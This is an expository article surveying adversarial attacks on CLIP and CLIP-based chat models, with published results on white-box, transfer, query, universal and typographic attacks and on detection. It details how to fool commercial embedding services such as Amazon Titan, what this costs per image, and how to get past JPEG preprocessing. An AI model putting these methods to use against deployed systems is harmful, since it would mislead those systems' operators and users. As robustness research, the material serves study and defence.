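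Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 2/255 and a step of 1/255. If raising the value increases the loss, the first step takes it to 121 and the second to 122. A third step in the same direction would reach 123, outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 122. If the gradient's sign has flipped by the third step because other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 121. All 150,528 values move at once, and each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder.

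The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for it.

### The first attack on CLIP

In January 2021, about a week after OpenAI released CLIP, Stanislav Fort reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that such an attack works easily. He tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, using only the ten class names as prompts, and it classified unaltered images with 87.37% accuracy without any training on the task. He then picked a wrong label for an image and altered the image by following the gradient towards that label, with a step size chosen "at random". In fewer than 100 steps, CLIP typically gave the wrong label a probability above 90%, while the picture looked much the same.

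Fort also tested whether the attack depended on the exact words he had optimised for. He perturbed an image of an airplane until CLIP labelled it "frog", then replaced all ten class names with related ones, and CLIP labelled the image "toad". When he perturbed an airplane image so that CLIP labelled it "deer", CLIP also matched it to the description "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while it matched the original image to "vehicle that flies in the air". The effect was much weaker for vague descriptions like these than for near-synonyms.

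Fort concluded that the perturbed image looks like the target class to the model and doesn't exploit a quirk of one label. The second claim is well supported, but the first is harder to establish, because the geometry of the shared space would produce the same result whether or not it were true. Let a and b be the text embeddings of "dog" and "hound", scaled to length one, and let c be the cosine between them. Then b is the sum of c times a and a part at right angles to a. If an attack raises an image's cosine with "dog" by 0.1 and doesn't change the image's component along that other part, the cosine with "hound" rises by 0.1c. Near-synonyms have a high c and long descriptions a lower one, which fits the weaker effect Fort saw with long descriptions.

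This holds whether the perturbation contains faint dog-like features or meaningless pixel patterns that happen to push the embedding towards "dog". Comparison with the text embeddings can't distinguish the two cases, because it uses only the image's final embedding. The evidence has to come from the image side, for example from whether an unrelated model also classifies the perturbed image as a dog.

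Keeping the prompts secret offers little protection, because an attacker can guess near-synonyms. Better prompts don't help either. Wang and colleagues, who built the RoZ benchmark, gave six CLIP models automatically searched prompts, and all six scored 0% under an iterated attack at 8/255.

An attacker can also work without text, by pushing an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. Schlarmann and colleagues did this to 500 ImageNet images with perturbations of 4/255. The squared distance between the original and attacked embeddings averaged 904 for the standard encoder and 82 for one they had fine-tuned to resist such attacks.

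### Weak attacks overstate robustness

Fort's demonstration did not set a fixed perturbation budget, so it does not measure robust accuracy. Measuring robust accuracy also requires a strong attack, because every image that a weak attack fails on is counted as robust.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) is the usual safeguard. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every one. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes the DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

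AutoAttack is slow. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that running it on 1,000 images for a single defended classifier took 5.4 hours on a modern graphics processor. Researchers are therefore tempted to take shortcuts, and several published results show the problems this causes.

*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) finds CLIP more robust than XCiT-L12, a model trained to resist attacks, based on what it calls "quick experiments" with FGSM, a single-step attack. The paper also notes that CLIP's answer changes to the attacker's target as the attack continues. In RoZ, a supervised ViT-B/32 keeps 22.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but only 2.1% under the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes 12 smaller steps. The accuracy of CLIP's largest ResNet falls from 14.6% under FGSM to 0% under BIM.

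An attack run for too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CLIP-based chat model LLaVA to make it output an exact sentence of their choosing. They tried six sentences on 25 images each at 2/255. The attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all 150 with 10,000 steps, so stopping at 500 would have made LLaVA look about 40% robust. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough.

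In RoZ's CIFAR-10 results, an undefended supervised ViT-B/16 keeps about 91% accuracy under FGSM, BIM and a third attack of the same kind, but scores 0% under DeepFool. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. Its median perturbation for this model is 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, far inside the budget of 8/255 (0.031), so the true robust accuracy is zero, not 91%. The three failed attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which vanishes when the model is so confident that its probability rounds to 1. DeepFool uses differences between logits instead, so a saturated softmax probably explains the difference in results. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and the DLR loss exists largely to get around it.

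A robust accuracy of zero, as CLIP has, needs no such caution.

### The same sketches under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps. They used 1,000 images from each of 14 test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

| Test set | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
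|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PCAM (tissue samples, two classes) | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of the 13 sets other than ImageNet | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In RoZ, CLIP clearly beats supervised models of every architecture on the two test sets ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Yet it misclassifies almost all of these images when an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 2/255, which Schlarmann and colleagues call completely imperceptible. Under this attack, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.1%, and it drops to zero when the limit is raised to 4/255.

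The sample is large enough for this conclusion. If none of 1,000 randomly sampled images withstands an attack, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such images would.

The PCAM results show how much control the attacker has. CLIP is barely more accurate than random guessing between the two classes on unaltered images, and under attack it gets every image wrong. Random guessing would still be right half the time because it ignores the image, whereas CLIP's answers depend on the pixels, which the attacker can change.

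The table can't show whether robustness to natural shift gives slight protection, because every score is at or near zero. A smaller perturbation budget might reveal differences between the test sets, but even at 1/255, the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 in the same study scores 0.0% on ImageNet and averages 0.3% on the other 13 sets.

Xing and colleagues found slightly more at the same budget. Their 2.7% average over 16 datasets comes from PGD with only ten steps, so part of it is probably the weakness of the attack. At 4/255 their average is 0.09%. The images that remain correct at 1/255 are unevenly distributed:

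| Dataset | No attack | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 96.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 87.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | 85.1% | 0.7% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.9% | 0.7% |

CLIP has similar accuracy on Caltech101, OxfordPets and Food101 without an attack, but under attack it keeps more of that accuracy on Caltech101. One plausible reason is that the prompts for two breeds of cat have similar embeddings, so a smaller change in the image embedding is enough to switch the prediction from one breed to the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP also loses more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10, and the ten classes are equally distinct in both. CIFAR-10's images are much smaller and contain less detail, which may explain that difference.

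*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports 0.0% accuracy under attack for the undefended CLIP ViT-B/16 on each of eight datasets, where the model averages 61.4% without an attack.

### Is CLIP more fragile than a supervised model?

Supervised classifiers without a defence also fail under white-box attack, so CLIP's zero accuracy might not be unusual. Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP and supervised models of the same architectures on 1,000 random ImageNet images. At their budget of 8/255, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero, too low for a useful comparison. They also report the median size of the smallest perturbation that each attack found, written as a decimal (1/255 is about 0.0039). The table gives accuracies under BIM and medians under DeepFool.

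| Architecture | Supervised, accuracy at 8/255 | CLIP, accuracy at 8/255 | Supervised, median perturbation | CLIP, median perturbation | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| ResNet-101 | 0% | 0% | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2.1% | 0% | 0.0049 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 4 |

On these numbers, fooling CLIP's ResNet-50 takes a perturbation only a tenth as large as fooling its supervised counterpart. The budget of 8/255 is about 16 times the supervised model's median perturbation and 157 times CLIP's, so both models unsurprisingly fail.

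Some of this difference comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues take the median "over all samples". If that includes images a model already gets wrong, those images count as zeros because they need no perturbation. CLIP's ResNet-50 gets 40% of ImageNet wrong, so its overall median would be the 16th percentile of perturbation size among the images it gets right. For the supervised ResNet-50, which gets 24% wrong, it would be the 34th percentile.

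If the distances are spread evenly near zero, moving from the 16th percentile to the 34th about doubles the distance. That would reduce the ratio of ten to about five, and the same correction gives ratios of roughly three to four for the other three architectures. An even spread is a crude assumption, but the distribution would have to be very lopsided for clean accuracy to explain all of the difference. A median over only the images that both models classify correctly would show whether it does.

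Rounding matters less. The figure of 0.0002 has a single digit and could stand for anything from 0.00015 to 0.00025, so the ratio for ResNet-50 is between about 8 and 14. The BIM medians are less informative. To three decimals, they are 0.001 for all six CLIP models, well above the DeepFool values, which suggests that BIM's search couldn't go any lower. The sample of 1,000 images isn't a serious problem, since random sampling moves a median by only one or two percentiles.

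DeepFool may overstate the robustness of the supervised vision transformers. At 8/255, the supervised ViT-B/32 has 9.3% accuracy under DeepFool but 2.1% under BIM, so DeepFool evidently misses some small adversarial perturbations. Using BIM's median perturbation for that model, 0.004, lowers the ratio from six to five.

Differences in training are harder to remove. OpenAI modified the ResNets it used in CLIP, so the architectures don't match exactly, and the two kinds of model were trained on different images with different objectives. The supervised models also have the advantage of having been trained on ImageNet, as they do under natural shift. Training on ImageNet's labels favors models that keep its images away from the class boundaries.

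RoZ's CIFAR-10 results allow a partial check of whether the supervised models do better on ImageNet because they were trained on similar images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the supervised models are ImageNet networks with a new linear classifier fitted to CIFAR-10. CLIP's ResNets now need larger perturbations than the supervised ones, the reverse of the ImageNet result. The median under DeepFool is 0.0002 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.0001 for the supervised version, and 0.0004 for CLIP's ResNet-101 and 0.0002 for the supervised version. The supervised transformers still need larger perturbations than CLIP's, by a factor of five for ViT-B/32 but only 1.3 for ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues also think that the similarity between training and test images is the main reason the supervised models do better on ImageNet.

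CLIP is probably several times more fragile on ImageNet than a supervised model of similar design, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. The difference would show only at very small perturbation budgets. The median perturbation needed to fool the supervised transformers is about 1/255, so they would still classify roughly half of ImageNet pictures correctly at that budget under these attacks, though longer attacks would lower that share. CLIP's ViT-B/32 classifies none correctly at the same budget.

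The comparison for the ResNets has limited practical relevance because the median perturbation for both models is at or below about half an 8-bit step. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore erase many of these perturbations. An attacker who has to deliver such a file must change some pixel values by at least one whole step, whichever model is the target.

### Using the sensitivity to detect attacks

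Imperceptible perturbations shift CLIP's embeddings even when they were designed to fool a different model. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use this shift to detect attacks on other models. They attacked four ordinary classifiers, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and passed the attacked images to an unmodified CLIP. The images' embeddings shifted in a consistent direction, and the shift grew with the budget.

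A simple detector measures how close an image's embedding is to the point where the embeddings of strongly perturbed images end up. The score below, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The images come from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.9% |
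| PGD | 89.2% |
| AutoAttack | 87.8% |
| Square (uses only the model's outputs) | 85.4% |
| BIM | 82.4% |
| DeepFool | 66.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 66.3% |

The detector most often misses the two attacks that look for the smallest sufficient perturbation. The others may use the whole budget of 8/255, although CLIP's accuracy is already zero at 2/255.

Krakover and colleagues' full method compares each image with ten prompts, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It standardises the ten cosine similarities using 200 clean images and combines them into one score along their main direction of variation. On three of the four classifiers, the method had the best average result of those they compared. The prompts may work for reasons other than their meaning, because another prompt with a similar meaning separated clean from attacked images poorly.

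The detector's success is direct evidence that CLIP's image embedding depends on more than what a person can see in the picture. Two images that look identical to a person, and would get the same caption, have measurably different embeddings. An attacker with CLIP's weights uses this sensitivity to move the embedding in a direction they choose.

Attacks on CLIP itself leave a different trace. Xing and colleagues added random noise n to an image and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

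$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

For noise of up to 4/255, τ was unusually small for PGD-attacked images compared with clean ones, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Earlier work on other classifiers had found that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise, not less. False stability likely arises because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which moves the image well past the class boundary into a region where small changes have little effect. If an attack stopped at the boundary, a small change should be enough to restore the original label.

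False stability also explains why adding random noise doesn't counteract the perturbation. When Xing and colleagues added noise of up to 4/255 to images attacked at 1/255, average accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

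## Attacks without access to the model

CLIP's weights are public, but companies usually keep the image-text models in their products secret. Attackers must then either compute a perturbation on another model or use the target's outputs to work out which changes help. Wang and colleagues tried both approaches in RoZ, and only one was very effective, even though tiny perturbations defeat CLIP when the attacker has its weights.

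The transfer attacks computed perturbations on a ResNet-152, a supervised ImageNet model, and fed the perturbed images to the other models. The query attacks used only the output probabilities of the model under attack. Both types of attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | Transfer from ResNet-152 | Queries (NES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 47.9% | 57.9% |
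| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 51.8% | 30.5% |
| Supervised ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 44.5% | 57.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 62.6% | 42.8% |

The transfer column gives the lowest accuracy across four transfer attacks. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores between 61.0% and 62.8% under these attacks, compared with 63.4% without an attack. The attacks ran on 1,000 random images, while the clean figure comes from the full test set, so a standard error of about 1.5 points could explain most of the difference. An attack that uses the model's own weights reduces its accuracy to zero with the same budget. Query attacks lower accuracy by 22 to 29 points for the CLIP models and by 7 to 19 points for the supervised models.

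### Why the ResNet was a poor surrogate

A transfer attack requires the surrogate's weights (here the ResNet-152's) and some idea of the target's task, but no contact with the target until the perturbed images are submitted to it. Two of the four methods in RoZ, FGSM and BIM, are standard gradient attacks. The other two are designed to avoid perturbations that work only on the surrogate. MIM averages the gradient over successive steps, and DIM also resizes the image at random before each step.

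Success depends on how far the gradients of the two models agree. Take again the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and let all the weights have the same size m. If the perturbation has the right sign at a fraction a of the pixel values, it moves the score by

$$(2a-1)\,\varepsilon m n$$

With full access, a is 1 and the score moves by the maximum, εmn. At a = 0.5, the changes cancel on average. A surrogate needs to be only slightly better than guessing to be useful. A perturbation that is right at only 51% of the values moves the score by 2% of the maximum, which for a picture with 150,528 values is nearly eight times as far as random noise of the same size typically moves it.

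The ResNet-152 met that standard for the supervised ResNets, which lost 28 and 32 points. CLIP's ResNets lost about 8, and the vision transformers lost between 2 and 5, whether or not they were CLIP models. CLIP's resistance here therefore has little to do with anything specific to CLIP, since a supervised ViT-B/32 resists equally well because it also differs from a ResNet-152.

At larger perturbation budgets, transfer attacks fool CLIP's transformer sooner than the supervised one. For the median image, the most effective transfer method needed a change of 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1 to fool CLIP ViT-B/32, and 0.446 to fool the supervised version. The smaller change, about 30/255, is easy to see, and the larger one would spoil the image for a person too.

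### How queries replace the gradient

NES, the query attack in the table, estimates the target's gradient by trial and error. The attacker adds a small random pattern u to the image, then subtracts it instead, and compares the two losses. If adding the pattern gives the higher loss, the gradient points partly in the direction of u. Repeating this for q random patterns gives the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i,y)-L(x-\sigma u_i,y)\big]\,u_i$$

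where σ sets the size of the trial changes. The attacker then takes a step along the sign of the estimate, as in PGD, and starts again from the new image. RoZ's other query attack, SPSA, works in much the same way and gives nearly the same accuracies. Both need the probabilities that the model assigns, since a bare label would usually be the same for both trial images.

The estimate is very noisy. If the attacker tries 50 patterns (100 queries), the estimate in the linear model above has the right sign at only about 50.7% of the pixel values, and a step along it achieves about 1.5% of the maximum movement.

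The 1.5% in the example can be enough to fool CLIP. DeepFool's median perturbations, as a share of the 8/255 budget, suggest that an attack on the median image needs about 0.6% of the ideal movement against CLIP's ResNet-50 and 6% against the supervised one. Real networks aren't linear and RoZ's attacks took 12 steps, so this comparison shows only why a noisy attack can succeed against CLIP and fail against the supervised model.

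The same arithmetic suggests that a ResNet-152 has little in common with CLIP. If 0.6% of the ideal movement is enough for the median image and the transfer attack usually fails, the signs of the surrogate's gradient presumably match CLIP's at barely more than half of the pixel values.

The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this explanation. CLIP's ResNets need larger perturbations than the supervised ones on this dataset, so if closeness to a class boundary determines how well queries work, the ResNets' order should reverse. It does: under NES, CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps 17.7% accuracy and the supervised version 1.1%, while the figures for the ResNet-101 are 33.9% and 3.0%. The supervised ViT-B/32 needs larger perturbations than CLIP's on both datasets, and it still keeps more accuracy, 87.3% against 61.1%. That lead may be inflated, because NES measures changes in the same loss that failed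 to guide white-box attacks on a very confident supervised transformer.

A longer search can do far more damage than RoZ's 12 steps, as the attacks on commercial models below show.

### Surrogates from the same family

Attacks can transfer almost perfectly with a better surrogate. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked four models that place pictures and other inputs in one shared space. ImageBind extends a CLIP vision transformer to sound and thermal images. AudioCLIP adds sound to a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50. The other two come from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

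Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and gave each a random target label. Their attack minimizes 1 − cos(φ(x+δ), ψ(t)), where t is the target text, to bring the image's embedding as close as possible to the text's. The table shows how often the target model then predicted that label, at a budget of 16/255. This is a much stricter test than RoZ's, which counts any wrong label as a success, although the budget here is twice as large.

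| Surrogate | Target: ImageBind | Target: OpenCLIP ViT | Target: AudioCLIP | Target: OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between models with the same architecture, but almost never between models with different ones. All four models have a CLIP-style image encoder, so training on captioned web images is evidently not enough to make two models vulnerable to the same targeted perturbations. An untargeted attack might still have some effect across architectures, because it can succeed by pushing the image in any of many directions.

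The last row of the table shows an ensemble attack, which averages the loss over K surrogates:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\phi_k(x+\delta),\psi_k(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here K is 2, and the surrogates are the two OpenCLIP models, so the 100% scores against them are white-box results. ImageBind and AudioCLIP each have a close relative in the ensemble. The experiment therefore shows that one perturbation can fool two families of encoder at once, but it doesn't test whether the perturbation would fool a model from a third family.

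AudioCLIP also shows that further training can make an encoder less like the CLIP model it started from. The figures in the table are for a partly trained version that AudioCLIP's developers released for compatibility with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations didn't transfer to the version from the end of fine-tuning. If a company trains a public CLIP model for long enough, the original may therefore become a poor stand-in for the company's encoder, at least for targeted attacks.

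Other researchers have tried to improve the perturbation without adding surrogates. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews several set-level attacks, which optimise over a set of altered versions of the inputs instead of a single image. As in DIM, the aim is to find a perturbation that survives many small alterations, because it is less likely to depend on details of one surrogate.

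### Chat models that share an encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues found that perturbations transfer easily between two chat models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They altered pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, by up to 4/255 to make one model caption them badly, then gave the altered pictures to the other model. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people.

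| Images attacked through | LLaVA's score | OpenFlamingo's score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 79.7 |
| LLaVA | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | 25.5 | 1.1 |

Images perturbed to attack OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score by 78%, and those perturbed to attack LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's by 90%. Schlarmann and colleagues call this transfer surprising because the two systems use different language models and connect them to the image encoder in different ways.

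It is less surprising given that both systems use the same frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 as their image encoder. A perturbation can reach the language model only through the encoder's output. By attacking OpenFlamingo with full access, the attacker also gets full access to the part of LLaVA that processes images. Only the language model and the connecting layers are unfamiliar, and they receive an embedding that the attack has already corrupted. The result is good evidence that damage to CLIP's output carries over from one language model to another, but weak evidence of transfer between independent image encoders. (The transfer fails when the target uses an encoder trained to resist attacks.)

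A developer who builds a private chat model on an unmodified public encoder gives attackers an exact copy of the model's most exposed component, even if every other weight stays secret.

V-Attack (2025), a newer attack on LLaVA, has the same advantage because its surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, is also the image encoder in the LLaVA model it targeted. Nie and colleagues used it to perturb 300 COCO images by up to 16/255. A language model judged the results. Correct captions fell from 100% to 21.3%, and correct answers to questions about the images fell from 100% to 22.6%. The perturbation limit was four times the one Schlarmann and colleagues used, so the two results aren't comparable in strength.

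Qwen2.5-VL provides a better test because its developers trained its image encoder themselves. Nie and colleagues attacked it with M-Attack (2025), which uses an ensemble of surrogates, again at 16/255. Only 18.0% of its captions were correct. They give no score for the unaltered pictures, but 57.0% of captions were correct after a defence had processed the same attacked pictures. The model could evidently describe many of these pictures, so the perturbation presumably accounts for most of the 39-point difference. The attack did transfer to an independent encoder. Zhang and colleagues found near-zero success rates between architectures in *Adversarial Illusions*, but they required the attack to produce one particular label, whereas any wrong caption counts here.

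### Attacks on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model that Amazon offers online. Amazon doesn't disclose the model's architecture, weights or training data, but customers can send images or texts and get embeddings back. An attacker can therefore measure progress towards a target label by computing the cosine between the image's embedding and the label's embedding.

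One attack used Square, a query method that needs no gradients. It repeatedly makes a random change to a square region of the image and keeps the change if the objective improves. The objective rewards closeness to the target text and distance from other labels. A hybrid attack started this search from a perturbation computed on surrogate models. All attacks were limited to a perturbation of 16/255 and 100,000 queries per image.

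| Target and method | Success rate | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, queries only | 98% | 18,942 |
| AudioCLIP, queries only | 100% | 4,112 |
| Titan, queries only | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan, hybrid | 42% | 18,019 |

In the tests on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, the attacker forced a chosen label on nearly every image without using the model's weights. These results show how much the short query attacks in RoZ overstate robustness.

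Only 3% of the perturbations from the surrogates fooled Titan directly, compared with 90% for AudioCLIP and 100% for ImageBind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the hybrid attack may also work on models unrelated to the surrogates. The 3% rate makes a close relationship to their surrogates unlikely, though Titan could still have started as a CLIP model and been trained heavily since, as the final AudioCLIP was. Queries alone succeed 30% of the time, so they account for most of the hybrid attack's success on Titan.

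The benefit of the hybrid start is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested Titan on 50 images, so 30% and 42% are 15 and 21 successes. A difference of six images could easily be due to chance. However, a better starting point should help in principle, and the average number of queries also fell.

Zhang and colleagues give a price of $0.00006 per image query for Titan. At that price, the query attack costs about $1.26 per image and the hybrid attack $1.08, or roughly $4.20 and $2.60 per success once failures are counted. At the $0.0025 they quote for Google's Gemini Pro embedding, the query attack would cost about $52 per image. These prices would therefore do little to deter attackers. A provider could also look for thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) prefer transfer attacks partly because such query traffic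 looks suspicious.

The number of queries needed also depends on what the attacker wants the system to do. Zhang and colleagues stopped most searches as soon as the classifier chose the target label. At that point, images altered to fool ImageBind had an average cosine of 0.26 with the target text, slightly below the 0.29 of genuine pairs. A separate classifier never ranked the target label first for pictures generated from these embeddings. When the search ran for all 100,000 queries, the average cosine rose to 0.37, and the separate classifier ranked the target label first for 38% of the generated pictures.

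Hidden image processing is another obstacle for an outside attacker. In a white-box test at 16/255, JPEG compression before the encoder cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. After Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the success rates on compressed images rose to 88% and 94%, respectively. An attacker who expects compression can therefore allow for it in advance, but this weakens the attack on uncompressed images, where the new perturbations fooled ImageBind only 72% of the time.

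Attacks on commercial chat models date back to at least 2023, when researchers attacked Google's Bard with what Schlarmann and colleagues describe as large perturbations. Nie and colleagues list three methods from 2025, M-Attack, V-Attack and FOA-Attack, among those that compute a perturbation on CLIP and can mislead closed-source systems. They tested M-Attack and V-Attack themselves, but only on open models and with a budget of 16/255. That is four times the usual budget for ImageNet, so success at that level is poor evidence that imperceptible changes of 1/255 or 2/255 would work.

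### One perturbation for many images and models

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. The order of two operations in the definition of robust accuracy distinguishes the two cases:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

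In a universal attack, the attacker chooses one perturbation δ for the whole distribution of images, while ordinary robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who chooses δ separately for each image. A model's accuracy under a universal attack can therefore never fall below its robust accuracy at the same budget.

In the linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack uses the same perturbation for all images of a class. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so a universal perturbation works only to the extent that different images share vulnerable directions. The attacker finds these directions by averaging over many images, much as ordinary training does.

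Earlier attacks, among them AdvCLIP, ETU and C-PGC, had already found universal perturbations for CLIP. Huang and colleagues wanted one that would also carry over to unfamiliar datasets, encoders and tasks. Their method, X-Transfer, looks for a pattern that moves every image's embedding away from its original position:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(\phi_i(x+\delta),\phi_i(x)\big)\right]$$

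The φ_i are the image encoders of k surrogate CLIP models. This untargeted version uses no labels or text. A targeted version raises the cosine similarity between the perturbed images and a text the attacker chooses. The attacker needs images (Huang and colleagues used ImageNet) and public encoders, but not the victim's images, weights or outputs.

Averaging over many surrogates is expensive, because each one requires its own gradient at every step. X-Transfer keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and uses only a quarter of them at a time. It chooses those with the highest value of

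$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where R_i is a running average of the loss on encoder i, n_i counts how often the method has chosen that encoder, and n counts all choices so far. A high loss means that the perturbed images still lie close to the originals, so the first term favours encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely tried.

Suppose n is 100. Encoder A has a running loss of 0.3 after 40 choices, and encoder B has a loss of 0.2 after 10. Their scores are 0.3 + 0.48 = 0.78 and 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16, so B ranks first, although the pattern currently fools it better. If B's loss stays low, its second term shrinks as it is chosen more often, and A eventually ranks above it.

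Huang and colleagues report that a single pattern from this procedure fools CLIP encoders in classification and retrieval, and chat models in captioning and question answering. It outperformed six earlier universal attacks, and its success grew with the size of the pool. Other rules for selecting encoders also worked, and a single encoder per step was enough for the pattern to transfer.

The benefit of a larger pool fits *Adversarial Illusions*, where a perturbation transferred when the surrogates included a model related to the target. The smallest pool contains four encoders from each of four architectures, including ResNets and two sizes of vision transformer. With 64 encoders in the pool, nearly all public CLIP models will have a close relative there. Where the chat models use CLIP encoders, their failures also resemble the transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. The results are therefore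 stronger evidence about the CLIP family than about systems with other kinds of image encoder.

The default budget is 12/255, three times the usual one for ImageNet, so a careful viewer may notice the pattern. In exchange, the attacker does the heavy computation only once. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of their universal perturbations, and using one requires only adding it to an image.

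## Written words that override the object

Some attacks on CLIP need neither a surrogate model nor any computation. In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that the model classified an apple as an iPod after somebody stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

The attack exploits CLIP's ability to read, which CLIP developer Alec Radford noticed only after it had appeared. He later proposed testing whether written words could mislead the model. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran those tests and looked for the cause inside the image encoder.

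### Neurons for a thing, its drawing and its name

Each neuron in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet encoders computes one feature of the image. Goh and colleagues looked at which pictures raise each neuron's output most. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a human brain cell, reported in 2005, that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a face-detecting neuron in Inception, an older vision network, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

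In this section, "reading" means that a picture of a word moves the image embedding towards the word's meaning. CLIP's reading is imprecise. When Goh and colleagues compared the embeddings of pictures of words, the nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". They found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning, although the model could tell many scripts apart. An experimental version that predicted captions word by word, with no contrastive loss, had neurons similar to CLIP's, so the loss function probably does not produce them.

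The neurons also respond to things associated with their main subject, so an attacker doesn't need to write the name of the target class. For example, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to an image of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

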